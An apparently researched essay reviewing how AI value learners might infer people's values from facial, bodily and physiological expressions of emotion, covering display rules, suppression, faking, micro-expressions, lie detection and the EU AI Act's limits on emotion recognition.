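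A word like "angry" also leaves out what the anger is about. Ong and colleagues point out that a person may be angry about losing or angry that the process was unfair. A value learner would draw opposite lessons from these, since someone who objects to the process might accept losing a fair contest. Ong and colleagues think the standard Bayesian models can't yet represent this kind of detail.

Luo and colleagues define joy in formal logic. Their robot has to work out whether its user cares about a cup or the coffee in it. It treats the two explanations as arguments that attack each other, so at first it accepts neither. When the user drops an empty cup and stays calm, her reaction creates a blocking argument, which attacks the claim that she values the cup. Nothing attacks the blocking argument, so the robot accepts it, rejects the cup explanation and accepts the coffee explanation.

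A person could easily check why the robot reached its conclusion, but a user who hid her distress would still mislead it. The robot could be more cautious if it used probabilities. Suppose a user who loves the cup would hide her distress 40% of the time in company, and a user who doesn't care would look calm 95% of the time. If the two possibilities were equally likely beforehand, her calm face lowers the chance that she loves the cup to 30%. That is still high enough that the robot might hold off on throwing away the pieces.

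The logical model also assumes that an expression concerns only one value at a time and that the observer believes it. It can list the values a person holds but can't yet rank them, and the ranking is the important part for the dinner guest. Luo and colleagues suggest ranking as future work and report no experiments.

### Emotions first, statements second

All of these methods need figures for how people with given values would react. Researchers can't get them from a record of reactions, because many different sets of values fit the same record. Wu and colleagues got theirs by asking people how Grace would look. Stuart Armstrong's 2017 post *Normative assumptions* proposes that AI should likewise start from people's own understanding of emotion.

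Armstrong first considers why we can't just ask people what they value. People mislead each other, and their opinions are biased and inconsistent. Engineers could train a system to discount unreliable statements, but people would have to label the unreliable ones, and their labels would be opinions with the same faults. He thinks a definition of human values built this way would be somewhat useful but would probably fail badly in unusual cases.

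Armstrong argues that people tell each other's values from their mistakes with a shared sense of what shouldn't matter. He prefers cereal to curry at breakfast and curry to cereal at lunch, and nobody calls this irrational, because the time of day is a reasonable thing to care about. A random number is not. His three pricing cases apply the same test:

| What changes the price a buyer will pay | Armstrong's judgement |
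|---|---|
| Hearing an irrelevant number in a calm room | Bias |
| Being insulted or complimented by the seller | Somewhere in between |
| The same insult or compliment, broadcast to the world | Perfectly rational |

He hasn't tested the second and third cases, but would bet that compliments raise the price. He explains the different judgements by saying that people understand themselves through stories containing a few complex emotions, such as shame and joy. Public humiliation fits easily into such a story, but a fondness for prices close to a number you heard a minute ago doesn't, so people regard that fondness as a quirk they could lose without becoming someone else.

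A reader's comment under the post makes this point using money pumps. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap, and can end up with the thing she started with and less money. Economists use this to show that such preferences are irrational. But she might enjoy swapping and be paying for entertainment, and only a view of what people care about can rule that out.

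Armstrong would therefore have people choose the emotions and narratives they think are important, and train an AI to recognise these about as well as humans do. The AI would then study many human statements about values, including statements about how far to trust other statements, without labels showing which are true. It would also ask people questions, often in terms of the original categories, and learn from their feedback on its conclusions.

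Such a system would already have a model of embarrassment and of what people will do to be good friends. If the guest told it that dinner was lovely, it could interpret her compliment as kindness to the cook and leave open whether she liked the food.

One objection is that this is still just asking people, since humans have to label the emotions. Armstrong replies that everything we train an AI on is a human answer of some sort, and that some ways of using those answers work better than others. When people supply the main categories, they give the system a hint about what they consider important. He suspects a system that has to invent its own categories from a pile of statements is more likely to reach a pathological result.

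The reply deals with the charge of circularity, but the claim that his order of training works better is a hunch. The shoe-shop benchmark offers a little indirect support. The paper that introduced it also presents a method in which a model lists what happens in a video, then considers what each event means to each person, including whether they can cope with it and whether it breaks a social norm. The model decides what anyone feels only after these steps. The method did better than every other model tested on all five kinds of question. This result suggests that psychological categories chosen in advance help AI to interpret emotions, though it doesn't show that they help with values.

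Armstrong admits that his account is vague. People's narratives are as inconsistent as their values, and different cultures would resolve the inconsistencies very differently. A system trained on one group's idea of shame would apply it to everyone else.

### Confident mistakes

Wu and colleagues found out what happens when a good method starts from a wrong assumption about the situation. In the story used in their later experiments, Grace finds an unlabelled container of white powder at a chemical factory and puts some in John's coffee. Versions of the story differ in whether she believes the powder is sugar or poison, and whether she wants John to live or die.

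Participants could identify both her belief and her desire from one expression when her action made sense, for example when she wanted him dead and thought the powder was poison. They couldn't generally do that in the plane-crash story, so knowing what she did helped.

In other versions her action made no obvious sense. For example, she wanted John to live and thought the powder was poison, but put it in his coffee anyway, as she might if someone held a gun to her head. John survived, and she looked happy and surprised. Participants correctly inferred that she wanted him to live, but despite her surprise they also inferred that she had thought the powder was sugar. In all four such versions, they rated a belief she did not hold as more plausible than the one she did. A second group, who also saw her face before the outcome, identified her belief correctly in only one of the four.

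The Bayesian model made the same mistakes because it also assumed that people do what gets them what they want. The researchers note that this assumption fails in cases of coercion, addiction and compulsion. Getting someone's values right is particularly important in those cases, and the person's face may be the only sign that they aren't acting freely.

A mistaken display rule has a similar effect, and more data can make the error worse. Using the numbers from the dish example, suppose a system treats the guest as eating alone when the cook is listening from the kitchen. She dislikes the dish but smiles. The system assigns a 90% probability to her liking it, when the probability should be 56%. She smiles politely at the same dish on two more evenings. If the system treats each smile as separate evidence, it multiplies the odds by 9 each time and reaches 729 to 1, or 99.9%. With the right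 display rule, the same calculation gives about 2 to 1, or 68%.

A system can also make the opposite mistake and discount a sincere reaction. Ong and colleagues warn that observers may apply their own culture's norms about emotion to someone from another culture. If the guest comes from a family that is frank about food, her smile in front of the cook may be as sincere as one in private. A system built to treat everyone's smile as politeness would give her smile too little weight.

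One remedy is to have the system allow for error about the context. If it assigns a one in five chance to the cook being able to hear, the probability of a smile from someone who dislikes the dish rises from 0.1 to 0.22, and the probability that the person likes the dish is 80% after the first smile instead of 90%. But this works only for possibilities that the designers included. A system that leaves out the possibility that the cook can hear will put the probability at 99.9% by the third dinner, and will have no reason to ask her.

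## How well faces and bodies show what is felt

The Bayesian models need figures for how often people with a given feeling show it. Psychologists have measured this in faces and bodies, mostly in laboratories where people had little reason to hide what they felt. Feelings should be easier to read under these conditions, so a system that can't read them there is unlikely to do better when people hide their feelings.

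### Missing signs and misleading signs

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) judges facial expressions by their reliability and specificity. Reliability is how often an emotion produces its supposed sign, such as how often angry people scowl. Specificity is how rarely the sign appears without the emotion. People also scowl when they are confused or have indigestion, which makes scowling less specific to anger.

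As with brain activity, how much a scowl reveals depends on both of these and on how common the emotion is. Suppose someone is angry 10% of the time and scowls 22% of the time when she is.

| | If she scowls in 5% of other moments | If she scowls in 1% of other moments |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that she is angry when she scowls | 33% | 71% |
| Chance that she is angry when she doesn't scowl | 8% | 8% |

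A scowl can be good evidence of anger even if she rarely scowls when angry, as long as she hardly ever scowls for other reasons. But the absence of a scowl is very weak evidence against anger, lowering the chance only from 10% to 8%. If she scowled in 90% of her angry moments, a calm face would lower it to about 1%. The robot that ruled out the cup because its owner stayed calm was assuming that its owner's anger would almost always show.

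Researchers usually check whether a sign does better than chance, which can be a very low standard. People matching faces to 51 emotions would get about 2% right by guessing, so someone who gets 10% right does five times as well as chance but is still wrong nine times out of ten. Barrett and colleagues therefore use stricter standards from earlier research: rates of 70% to 90% are strong evidence that an expression signals an emotion, 40% to 69% moderate, and 20% to 39% weak.

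A person's habits can also distort the results. Someone who scowls throughout an experiment will seem to scowl reliably when angry, even though her scowl doesn't distinguish anger from anything else she feels.

### Scowls and anger

The review covers more than 1,000 findings, according to the Association for Psychological Science, whose journal published it. They come from adults in several cultures, infants, children and people born blind. Most concern six emotions: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise.

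In a typical experiment, researchers show people a photograph or film clip, or describe an event such as the death of a cousin. They usually ask the participants what they feel, to check that the material evoked the intended emotion. Trained coders or software then record which facial muscles move, and the researchers compare these movements with the expression they expected.

Barrett and colleagues conclude that people smile when happy, frown when sad and scowl when angry more often than chance, but not reliably or specifically enough to diagnose an emotion from a face. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* cites pooled results from 76 studies with 4,487 participants. On average, the expected expression appeared in 22% of emotional episodes. The correlation between the expression and a measure of the emotion was 0.31,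 so one accounts for about a tenth of the variation in the other.

A system that looked only for the standard expressions would therefore miss nearly four out of five emotional episodes. Even professional actors trying to convey an emotion don't consistently make the standard faces. In the photographs the paper analyses, they portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise with at least moderate reliability and specificity.

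These figures may not carry over to everyday life. A film clip in a laboratory probably provokes milder feelings than a row with a neighbour. Barrett and colleagues also point out that researchers almost never establish independently that a participant feels the expected emotion. Some participants who didn't scowl may therefore not have been angry.

Psychologists disagree about why expressions vary so much. In the basic-emotion approach, each emotion has a typical expression, and display rules, suppression and other outside influences modify it. Other psychologists think the variation is part of the emotion. Someone angry at an obstacle might scowl, laugh or keep a straight face, depending on what will help her get past it.

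If the first group is right, a value-learning system with a good model of display rules could correct for them and recover the typical expression. If the second group is right, no typical expression exists, and the system needs information about the situation to interpret any face.

### Perhaps six emotions are too few

Cowen (2019) argues in his dissertation, *Mapping the passions*, that studies find a weak match between faces and feelings because they rely on six emotion categories, not because faces show emotion poorly. If a film meant to frighten people leaves one viewer in awe, her face may show awe, but a researcher looking for fear will count it as a failure. People also appraise the same event differently, so an insult that angers one person may amuse another. They may feel several emotions at once, or express them through a gasp or a change of posture, which a study of faces doesn't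 record.

Cowen and Keltner therefore asked people to judge much larger and more varied collections of expressions. Viewers consistently distinguished 28 emotions in 1,500 expressions of the face and body, and listeners distinguished 24 in 2,032 short sounds such as laughs and shrieks. Cowen estimates that neither the six standard emotions nor valence and arousal together capture more than 30% of the variation in the feelings people reliably report and the expressions they reliably recognise.

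But most of this work shows that observers agree about what an expression means, not that the person feels the emotion. Observers would also agree that the dinner guest looks pleased, whether or not the guest is.

Cowen's *Semantic Spaces, Big Data, and AI in Emotion Science* describes two later studies that address the question more directly. In the first, software found 16 types of facial expression in 6 million videos from 144 countries. Each type tended to appear in particular contexts, and these associations were 70% the same across 12 regions of the world. This is good evidence that expressions aren't arbitrary, though the researchers measured contexts, not feelings.

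The second study did ask people what they felt. Cowen and his colleagues recorded 45,231 reactions to 2,185 short videos, mostly in North America, Europe and Japan. Facial movements predicted at least 12 dimensions of reported experience, twice as many as the standard six emotions. Many facial movements accompanied similar experiences in Japan and the other regions but differed in intensity, so a system with data on these differences could adjust for them.

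This is the best evidence on Cowen's side, but it doesn't measure how often a system would be right about one person on one occasion. With that many independent reactions, even a correlation of 0.02 would be statistically significant. The software also labelled anyone in sunglasses as proud, and the researchers had to throw away many of its outputs. Cowen has a commercial interest in the question, because he later founded Hume AI, which builds models for reading emotion from faces and voices.

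Barrett and colleagues looked beyond the six emotions and found nothing that weakened their conclusions, but they admit there was little research to find. A database search for research on facial expressions of the six emotions returned more than 700 entries, while a similar search for love, shame, contempt, hate, interest, distress and guilt returned fewer than 70, too few to show that richer emotion categories fail.

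Using more emotion categories also makes false alarms a bigger problem. A person feels any one of 28 emotions less often than any one of six, so a system must raise fewer false alarms for most of its detections of that emotion to be right. If someone feels awe in 1% of her waking moments and looks awed in 5% of the others, most of her awed looks will be false alarms, even if she looks awed every time she feels awe.

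The two sides are closer than they appear. Both accept that expressions carry information and reject a fixed code that links six faces to six feelings. Cowen expects more data and finer categories to make the information much more useful, while Barrett expects much of the meaning to remain in the context.

### Hearts, sweat and posture

In 2018, Erika Siegel, Barrett and colleagues combined 202 laboratory studies of the autonomic nervous system, which controls heart rate, sweating and other functions that people don't consciously direct. Emotions clearly changed these functions, but the pattern of changes did not distinguish one emotion from another and varied considerably between instances of the same emotion.

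Even a wristband that combined several measurements might therefore not show whether its wearer was frightened or thrilled, but the wearer's posture sometimes does. Hillel Aviezer, Yaacov Trope and Alexander Todorov (2012) showed people photographs of professional tennis players who had just won or lost an important point. Viewers could tell winners from losers when they saw the body, with or without the face, but not when they saw only the face. When the researchers put a winner's face on a loser's body, or the reverse, viewers judged the face according to the body it was on.

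This is surprising because faces usually show valence better, as they did in *Read My Face* when people looked at pictures. Extreme joy and despair may look much more alike on the face than mild pleasure and displeasure. If so, a system trained on mild reactions could fail when a person cares most.

But the tennis experiment used still photographs, and a moving face might have been easier to read. It also used the result of the point as proof of what the player felt. A clenched fist may be partly a message to the opponent.

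Faces seem more informative when researchers follow the same person over time. Iris Mauss and colleagues (2005) recorded people's feelings, facial expressions and bodily reactions second by second during a film that was funny in parts and sad in others. Feelings and facial expressions rose and fell together quite closely, while bodily reactions were only modestly related to either. The more amused people were, the more closely their facial expressions matched their feelings.

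These results are compatible with the low averages in the larger reviews. One viewer may grin at the slightest joke while another barely moves her mouth, so a small smile from each means something different. Comparing each person with her own usual behaviour removes some of that difference, as it seemed to in Knierim and colleagues' study of teachers' voices.

### Happy to be killed

*Neural Network Based Facial Expression Analysis of GameEvents* (2018) shows what can happen when software infers feelings directly from expressions. The researchers filmed people playing a video game and used a neural network to label their expressions. The network rated players as happy when their character died, and much happier than when they killed an enemy.

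The researchers reviewed the recordings and found that the network was detecting expressions correctly. Players may laugh off a death, and "happy" is the closest available label for a laughing face. They may also frown in concentration as they kill enemies or escape danger, and the software can easily label that frown as anger. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the network's labels as feelings.

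If Hibbard's machine used labels like these to learn what players wanted, it would help their enemies kill them. If it were trained on the same labels to predict future happiness, its predictions would have the same fault.

The laughing players may still have been enjoying themselves. A game in which nobody could die would be dull, and a sudden, ridiculous death can be the best part of an evening. Their laughter doesn't show that they wanted to die more often, but it would be wrong to dismiss it as meaningless. The researchers call the players' true emotional state complex and ambiguous.

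Other evidence from games is more encouraging. *Inferring Player Experiences Using Facial Expressions Analysis* compared the facial expressions of people playing the puzzle game Portal 2 and the drawing game Draw My Thing with their answers to a questionnaire about their experience. The intensity of some expressions correlated significantly with what the players reported. Faces may be a fair guide to a player's overall experience of a game even if they are a poor guide to her feelings about one event in it.

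### An uncomfortable ride

A self-driving car could use its passengers' reactions to learn how they like to travel. *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 32 people in a moving simulator. The simulated car took a bend and braked for a stop sign, either calmly or more abruptly, and in some runs a pedestrian crossed in front of it. Passengers used a knob to rate their comfort continuously from 0 to 10.

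The knob readings showed clear discomfort during the bend and the braking. With the abrupt driving style, comfort dropped about twice as much when a pedestrian crossed.

The researchers then analysed the faces of 24 passengers during the most alarming version of the drive. Fifteen showed no detectable reaction, and fear was nobody's dominant expression. Eight of the nine who did react looked mainly happy, typically after the pedestrian had crossed, which may have been relief.

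Better software might not have helped much. When the researchers compared the recordings with the software's output, they found no visible reaction that the software had missed. But filming conditions were poor. The room was dim, the webcam sat above the screen, and some passengers wore large eye-tracking glasses. The passengers also knew they were in a simulator, and many said afterwards they had enjoyed it.

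Repeating the drive made faces even less useful. Only one of the passengers who had reacted did so as strongly the second time, and about half of the others showed no similar reaction. Yet their comfort ratings were fairly consistent between the two drives. A system that used only faces might infer that passengers had come to like the car's driving, when they had merely stopped being surprised by it.

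Skin conductance did better, and could distinguish the calm driving style from the abrupt one. The researchers trained neural networks to predict passengers' comfort ratings from different kinds of data:

| Data used | Average error, in points on the comfort scale | Predictions close enough to count as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Skin conductance | 1.66 | 55.5% |
| Vehicle motion | 1.33 | 62.9% |
| Both | 1.35 | 65.1% |

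A prediction counted as correct if it was within one point of a neutral rating or two points of the most extreme ratings. By this measure, the car's movements predicted a passenger's comfort better than her skin conductance did, and adding skin conductance made little difference. Van Elburg and colleagues call skin conductance a reliable indicator of discomfort, which seems too generous.

The comparison favours vehicle motion, because everyone experienced the same few drives and the test data contained nearly the same movements as the training data. On an unfamiliar road, signals from the passenger's body might add more. Motion also can't explain why the pedestrian made the abrupt drive so much worse, since the car approached the stop sign the same way whether or not anyone was crossing. The passengers were presumably worried about hitting someone, and that concern is what a value-learning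 system is meant to discover. Worry might raise their skin conductance, but motion sickness and mental effort also raise it.

### Asking the person or asking an onlooker

The software in the driving study had done well on standard tests. One test uses nearly 30,000 photographs from the internet that 40 people had labelled with emotions. A version of the software trained on a different collection matched the labels 75.6% of the time.

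Such a score measures agreement with onlookers who saw only a photograph. The people in the photographs never said what they felt. When the driving researchers compared the same software's output with passengers' own ratings, the software detected almost none of their discomfort. Both results can be true because software can accurately predict how a face looks to other people without accurately predicting how the person feels.

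Onlookers' labels are a particular problem when people are being polite. If 40 strangers label the dinner guest's smile "happy", software is scored as correct for giving the same answer and as wrong for detecting her distaste. More labels of this kind would only train the software to repeat the strangers' mistake more consistently.

Self-reports have weaknesses too. People may give the answer they think the researcher wants, or struggle to put a feeling into words, and asking them repeatedly can change the experience. Self-reports are still closer to felt emotion than a stranger's guess, and when someone's report doesn't match their face, researchers at least know there is a problem.

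Cowen describes a collection of more than 470,000 facial expressions from six countries, which Hume AI labelled using participants' own accounts of what their faces expressed. These labels may not match what the participants felt, because people can express joy without feeling it.

*Facial Emotion Recognition in VR Games* (2023) compared the emotions that software detected in players' faces with those the players said they had felt, using five recordings for each of two virtual-reality games. In one game, players reported feeling happy, neutral and surprised, and the software detected happy and neutral. The headset covered the eyes and brows, which people use a great deal to show surprise. The researchers conclude that software can accurately classify emotions from the rest of the face, but ten recordings are far too few to establish that.

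### Faces that move differently

A system can be accurate on average and still work badly for particular groups. Parkinson's disease often reduces facial movement, so a person with the condition may be amused or touched and hardly show it. A system trained on other people would classify her as indifferent to nearly everything. Because the cause is medical, watching her face for longer will not make it a more reliable guide to what she feels.

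Some autistic people show emotion less often in their faces, or in ways that non-autistic observers find hard to interpret. Training a system on observers' labels is especially risky here, because the system would reproduce the observers' misunderstandings. Self-reports can help, although some autistic people also find it hard to identify and describe their feelings.

Even healthy adults differ in the size and arrangement of their facial muscles, and some people lack parts of certain muscles. Barrett and colleagues also stress that people in different cultures communicate the same emotion differently. The driving study had to exclude some passengers because the software couldn't reliably read their expressions, for reasons that included glasses, a lowered head and skin tone.

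A system can reduce these errors by learning how each person normally behaves and asking her what her reactions mean, but only if it can notice that she is unusual.

### The European rules

The explanatory text of the European Union's AI Act also cites serious concerns about the scientific basis of systems that infer emotions. Recital 44 lists their main shortcomings as "the limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability", almost exactly the three that Barrett and colleagues had identified in research on facial expressions.

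Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer may not use cameras to check whether call-centre staff are cheerful, and a school may not use them to check whether pupils are bored. Outside these settings, the Act generally permits emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk and requires whoever uses it to inform the people affected.

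Besides poor accuracy, the recital's reasons for the ban include the intrusiveness of these systems and the imbalance of power between employers and workers, or schools and pupils. A perfect emotion detector would solve the accuracy problem but make the other two worse, because workers could no longer hide their feelings about their employers.

The ban would probably cover an office assistant that identified employees' emotions from their faces to work out what they value. It is less clear how the ban applies to the method Cui and colleagues used with the taxi, in which a network turns facial movements directly into a reward without naming an emotion. A warehouse robot trained this way would still learn from workers' frowns, and the workers would have much the same reasons to object.

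## What suppressing and faking emotion do to the signals

People's faces and bodies only loosely indicate what they feel, even when they have little reason to hide it. To find out how much less reliable these signals become when people hide an emotion, psychologists tell some people to conceal what they feel and compare them with others who react freely.

### Keeping a straight face

In 1993, the psychologists Gross and Levenson showed a short, disgusting film to 43 men and 42 women. Some just watched it, while the others had to behave so that an onlooker wouldn't know they felt anything.

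The people who hid their reactions showed less emotion but reported feeling as much disgust as the others. They moved less and their hearts slowed, but they blinked more, and their skin conductance and some cardiovascular measures suggested more activity in the sympathetic nervous system, which readies the body for action.

These people hid their disgust, so a camera would have underestimated it. A wristband that measured only heart rate would have underestimated it too. But electrodes on their fingers would have picked up more arousal than in people who felt just as disgusted and let it show.

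In Gross and Levenson's larger experiment, *Hiding feelings* (1997), 180 women watched a sad film, an amusing one and a neutral one. The half who hid their reactions were less expressive than the others during all three films. Suppression increased sympathetic activity in the heart and blood vessels during the sad and amusing films, but had no effect on the body during the neutral one.

Keeping a still face was apparently no strain during the neutral film, when there was no reaction to hide, so the extra arousal during the sad and funny films probably came from the effort of holding back a reaction. A calm face and an aroused body might therefore be a clue that someone is hiding a feeling, but they wouldn't show which feeling, because arousal rose during both films.

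Suppression also changed one of the feelings, amusement. Women who hid their reactions reported less of it, so if a camera detects less amusement when someone stifles a laugh, its reading is partly correct. Suppression has less effect on negative feelings, and *Regulation of positive and negative emotion* reports that experiments find it reduces them moderately or not at all.

Reappraisal, or rethinking the event, has a different effect from suppression. In *Antecedent- and response-focused emotion regulation*, some participants thought about a disgusting film in a way that would stop them feeling anything, while others hid their reactions. Both groups showed less emotion than people who just watched, but reappraisal reduced the disgust people felt, whereas suppression increased sympathetic activity.

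People can suppress almost all of their visible facial reaction when asked. *The simultaneous use of Emotional suppression and Situation selection to regulate emotions* measured activity in the facial muscles as people looked at pictures. Unpleasant pictures raised this activity to 151% of its resting level when people reacted freely, but only to 107% when they suppressed their reactions. For pleasant pictures, the figures were 156% and 103%.

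### A small effect on the body

Later research supports the effect on the face much better than the effect on the body. *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions* (Zaehringer, Jennen-Steinmetz and colleagues, 2020) combined experiments on several ways of controlling negative emotion, with 4,474 participants in all. It expressed each effect as the difference between people who controlled their emotions and people who didn't, divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

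| Measure | Average effect of suppression | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Skin conductance level | +0.11 | No |
| Heart rate | −0.09 | No |
| Finger temperature | −0.33 | Yes, suggesting more arousal |
| Average blood pressure | −0.34 | Yes, suggesting less arousal |
| Depth of breathing | −0.29 | Yes, suggesting less arousal |

The three significant effects are inconsistent on whether suppression increases or decreases arousal. Individual studies also conflicted, with some finding that suppression speeds up the heart and others finding that it slows the heart down.

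Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison group. Suppression raised skin conductance by 0.19 in experiments where the comparison group simply watched. It didn't in experiments where researchers told the comparison group to respond naturally, and there the people suppressing their emotions had slower heart rates than the comparison group. Zaehringer and colleagues suggest that telling people to respond naturally may make them pay more attention to their feelings. The instructions for suppression also varied, and included hiding an expression, trying not to feel an emotion and trying not to think about its cause.

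Even the effect of 0.19 would be of little use for spotting someone hiding her feelings. If readings follow a bell curve, a system that used skin conductance to guess who was suppressing an emotion would be right about 54% of the time. An earlier meta-analysis by Webb and colleagues, which Zaehringer and colleagues cite, pooled many bodily measures and found an overall effect of about the same size.

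*Anxiety, not regulation tendency, predicts how individuals regulate in the laboratory* tested whether bodily signals can show which strategy a person is using to regulate emotion. When participants' skin conductance was higher, they were more likely to be suppressing than reappraising. This may be because suppression takes more effort, or because people who reappraise feel less. A system that took high skin conductance as a sign of strong feeling would be right only if the second explanation holds.

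Suppressing an emotion makes a person's face look calmer than they feel. The effort of hiding it can also add arousal, but this effect is too small and inconsistent for a system to subtract from one person's readings.

### Practice and culture

Much of the early research took place in the United States, and suppression may work differently elsewhere. In *The Regulation of Induced Depression during a Frustrating Situation*, Chinese participants who suppressed their emotions reported no significant increase in depressed feelings, and their skin conductance was lower. If these measures reflect how they felt, their calm faces were fairly accurate signals. The task may also explain the difference, since a frustrating situation is unlike a disgusting film.

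Research on long-term health suggests the same, though less directly. *Exploring Cultural Influences in the Associations Between Emotion Regulation and Mental Health* reviewed 18 studies that compared East Asian and Western groups. In eight, the link between suppression and poorer mental health was weaker or absent among East Asians. In seven others, suppression was linked to poorer mental health in both groups. *Emotion suppression differentially moderates the link between stress and cardiovascular disease risk* (Watanabe, Kitayama and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier findings that link suppression to inflammation in Americans but not in Japanese people.

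These studies concern health over months or years, so they don't show what a sensor would record during a single dinner. One plausible explanation is that suppression takes less effort when people have practised it since childhood and everyone around them expects it. The people who hide their feelings most often might then show the fewest bodily signs of doing so. A system that learned those signs from Americans could fail to detect suppression in people in Japan and mistake their politeness for contentment.

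### Choosing what to show

Someone who suppresses an emotion only has to keep it off her face, while someone who fakes one has to decide which emotion to show and how strongly. *Value computations underpin flexible emotion expression*, a 2025 paper, treats both as decisions in which people weigh what they will gain or lose from an expression.

A simple formula, much cruder than the researchers' model, shows how this could work. Suppose a person feels happiness *h* and chooses to display happiness *x*. Looking happy is worth *r* per unit with this audience, and the strain of pretending grows with the square of the difference between display and feeling. She therefore picks the *x* that maximises

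rx − (x − h)²/2

The best choice is *x* = *h* + *r*. If her happiness is 3 and looking happy is worth 2, she displays 5. An observer who sees only the 5 can't tell whether she is mildly happy and wants to please others, or very happy and indifferent to what they think. The formula also covers suppression, because *r* is negative when showing an emotion would harm her. If her anger is 3 and she expects showing it to be worth −2, she displays 1.

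The researchers found that people held back anger when they expected that showing it would harm them socially. More surprisingly, people exaggerated their happiness when someone else made a fairer choice and held it back when the choice was less fair. They seemed to be presenting themselves as caring more about fairness than they privately did, and they adjusted their expressions more when their reputation was at stake.

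This kind of faking is a particular problem for value learning because it distorts what the system is meant to measure. Suppose someone's happiness is 3 after a fair choice and 1 after an unfair one. If she adds 1 to her display in the first case and subtracts 1 in the second, she displays 4 and 0, which doubles the difference from 2 to 4. A system that treated her displayed happiness as her real happiness would estimate that she cares about fairness twice as much as she does.

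A system that can recognise the exaggeration can still use it as evidence of what people think their audience values, as with the dinner guest's polite smile.

People are not good at spotting such displays. USC's *Emotion-reading algorithms cannot predict intentions via facial expressions* (2019), a university news article, describes a game that 700 people played for money. Smiling was the only expression that events in the game consistently provoked, and players smiled regardless of the reward or how fair the outcome was. This is compatible with the fairness result, since people may smile at every outcome but smile more at fair ones. Players were fairly inaccurate at reading one another's faces, and particularly poor at noticing when someone was controlling an expression.

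Jonathan Gratch, one of the researchers, concluded that the tests showed no association between expressions and what people feel. That seems too strong as a general rule, since pooled studies of facial expressions find a modest link. His conclusion may be about right for smiles between people playing for money.

A deliberate smile can also hide an unpleasant feeling. In *Smiling won't make you feel better*, researchers warned participants that a conversation with a stranger might make them anxious. They asked 54 people to keep a straight face throughout, and another 54 to smile naturally, showing their teeth, as often as they could. A camera would have recorded far happier faces in the second group, although both groups faced the same uncomfortable task. The paper's main finding is that smiling won't make people feel better but might make others like them more.

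### Looking for leaks

If people never concealed their feelings perfectly, a careful enough observer could detect them. Darwin thought that some emotions are too strong to hide or fake completely, and that the real feeling may leak through in the face. Psychologists later looked for such leaks in micro-expressions, which are brief, involuntary facial movements that don't match the emotion a person is trying to show.

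*MMME*, by Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), explains the theory in terms of two nerve pathways, one for deliberate facial movements and one for involuntary ones. When a person tries to keep her face neutral, the involuntary pathway may briefly override the deliberate one. Ma and colleagues say the resulting movement lasts between 1/25 and 1/2 of a second. An ordinary camera that takes 30 frames a second records at most 15 frames of it, and sometimes only one.

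To collect micro-expressions, researchers usually ask people to keep a neutral face while they watch emotional videos. Ma and colleagues did this with 75 people and recorded their brain activity, heart rate, breathing and sweating along with their faces. They report that the bodily signals made micro-expressions significantly easier to find and classify.

Micro-expressions were rare, however. The researchers found 634 in 2,890 trials, so at least 78% of the trials contained none. They also found 2,841 longer, ordinary expressions, even though people were trying to keep their faces still. So when someone's face shows no emotion, the absence of a micro-expression is poor evidence that she feels none.

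Micro-expressions are also hard to interpret. Among the earlier collections that Ma and colleagues compare, SMIC sorts its samples only into positive, negative and surprised. In CASME II, 102 of 247 samples are labelled "other", as are 84 of 159 in SAMM. CASME II also includes "repression" as an emotion, though that label doesn't identify the feeling being repressed.

The neutral face is a further limitation because, as Ma and colleagues point out, people outside the laboratory often hide a feeling by smiling or showing the opposite emotion. Some researchers have instead used poker games, television interviews and mock interrogations. These are more realistic, but talking moves the face and can obscure the faint movements the researchers are looking for.

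In *Dual Stream Independence Decoupling for True Emotion Recognition under Masked Expressions*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the emotions behind false expressions. They used 778 recordings of 22 people. Each person watched a video meant to induce one of six emotions, then immediately made a face the researchers specified. Wei and colleagues kept the recordings in which the face didn't match the video's intended emotion, such as a happy face after a sad video.

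Earlier systems looked at the moment when the false expression began, when the original expression often still showed. Wei and colleagues used the moment when the disguise was strongest. A standard neural network identified the original emotion 41% of the time at the start of the disguise and 37% at its peak. Wei and colleagues' network, which learns to separate features of the disguise from features of the feeling, reached 39% at the peak.

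Random guessing among six emotions would be right about 17% of the time if all were equally common. The true emotion never matched the displayed one in these recordings, so a system that recognised the disguise could rule out the displayed emotion and guess among the other five, with a 20% chance of being right. Although the network was wrong three times in five, it did much better than either kind of guessing, so even a full disguise seems to leave some trace.

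The "true" emotion in this experiment is the one the video was meant to induce, so someone who found the sad video dull would still count as sad. The network may also have learned how people move from watching a video to posing a face. That isn't the same as how a guest hides her distaste from the cook, because she chooses how to hide it and has to keep it up for an hour.

In *Beyond Multimodal Emotion Conflict*, Wang and Zhou (2026) propose a dataset with separate labels for the emotion a person shows, the emotion she feels, and whether she is concealing it. They would base the labels for hidden emotions on participants' own reports or on the design of the experiment, because a mismatch between a person's face and voice doesn't prove concealment. She may have mixed feelings or an unusual way of expressing herself. Editing a recording to put a happy face on a sad voice doesn't create an example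 of concealment either, since nobody in it was hiding anything.

This is the right distinction, although labels from either source can still be wrong about what someone felt. Wang and Zhou's paper is a research proposal, so it has no results yet.

### Lie detectors and bluffers

Lying is easier to study than hidden emotion because researchers can often check the facts. A polygraph records reactions such as pulse, breathing and sweating while an examiner asks questions, on the assumption that lying causes arousal. In *Lie to my face*, Shuster, Inzelberg and colleagues (2021) cite a reported accuracy of about 86%. But examiners ask different questions and set different thresholds for a lie. People can also suppress or fake the reactions, and stress or anger can produce them in someone who is telling the truth.

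Shuster and colleagues tried to detect lies from the face. They put pairs of people opposite each other, with electrodes over their cheek and eyebrow muscles. One person heard the Hebrew word for "line" or "tree" through an earphone, then repeated it or said the other word. The partner guessed whether this was a lie. Partners did no better than chance, even when the researchers paid them for correct guesses.

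A computer trained on each person's own lies and truths did better, distinguishing them with an average accuracy of 73% across 40 people. This figure may be too high, because the researchers searched thousands of time windows per person for ones that separated lies from truths.

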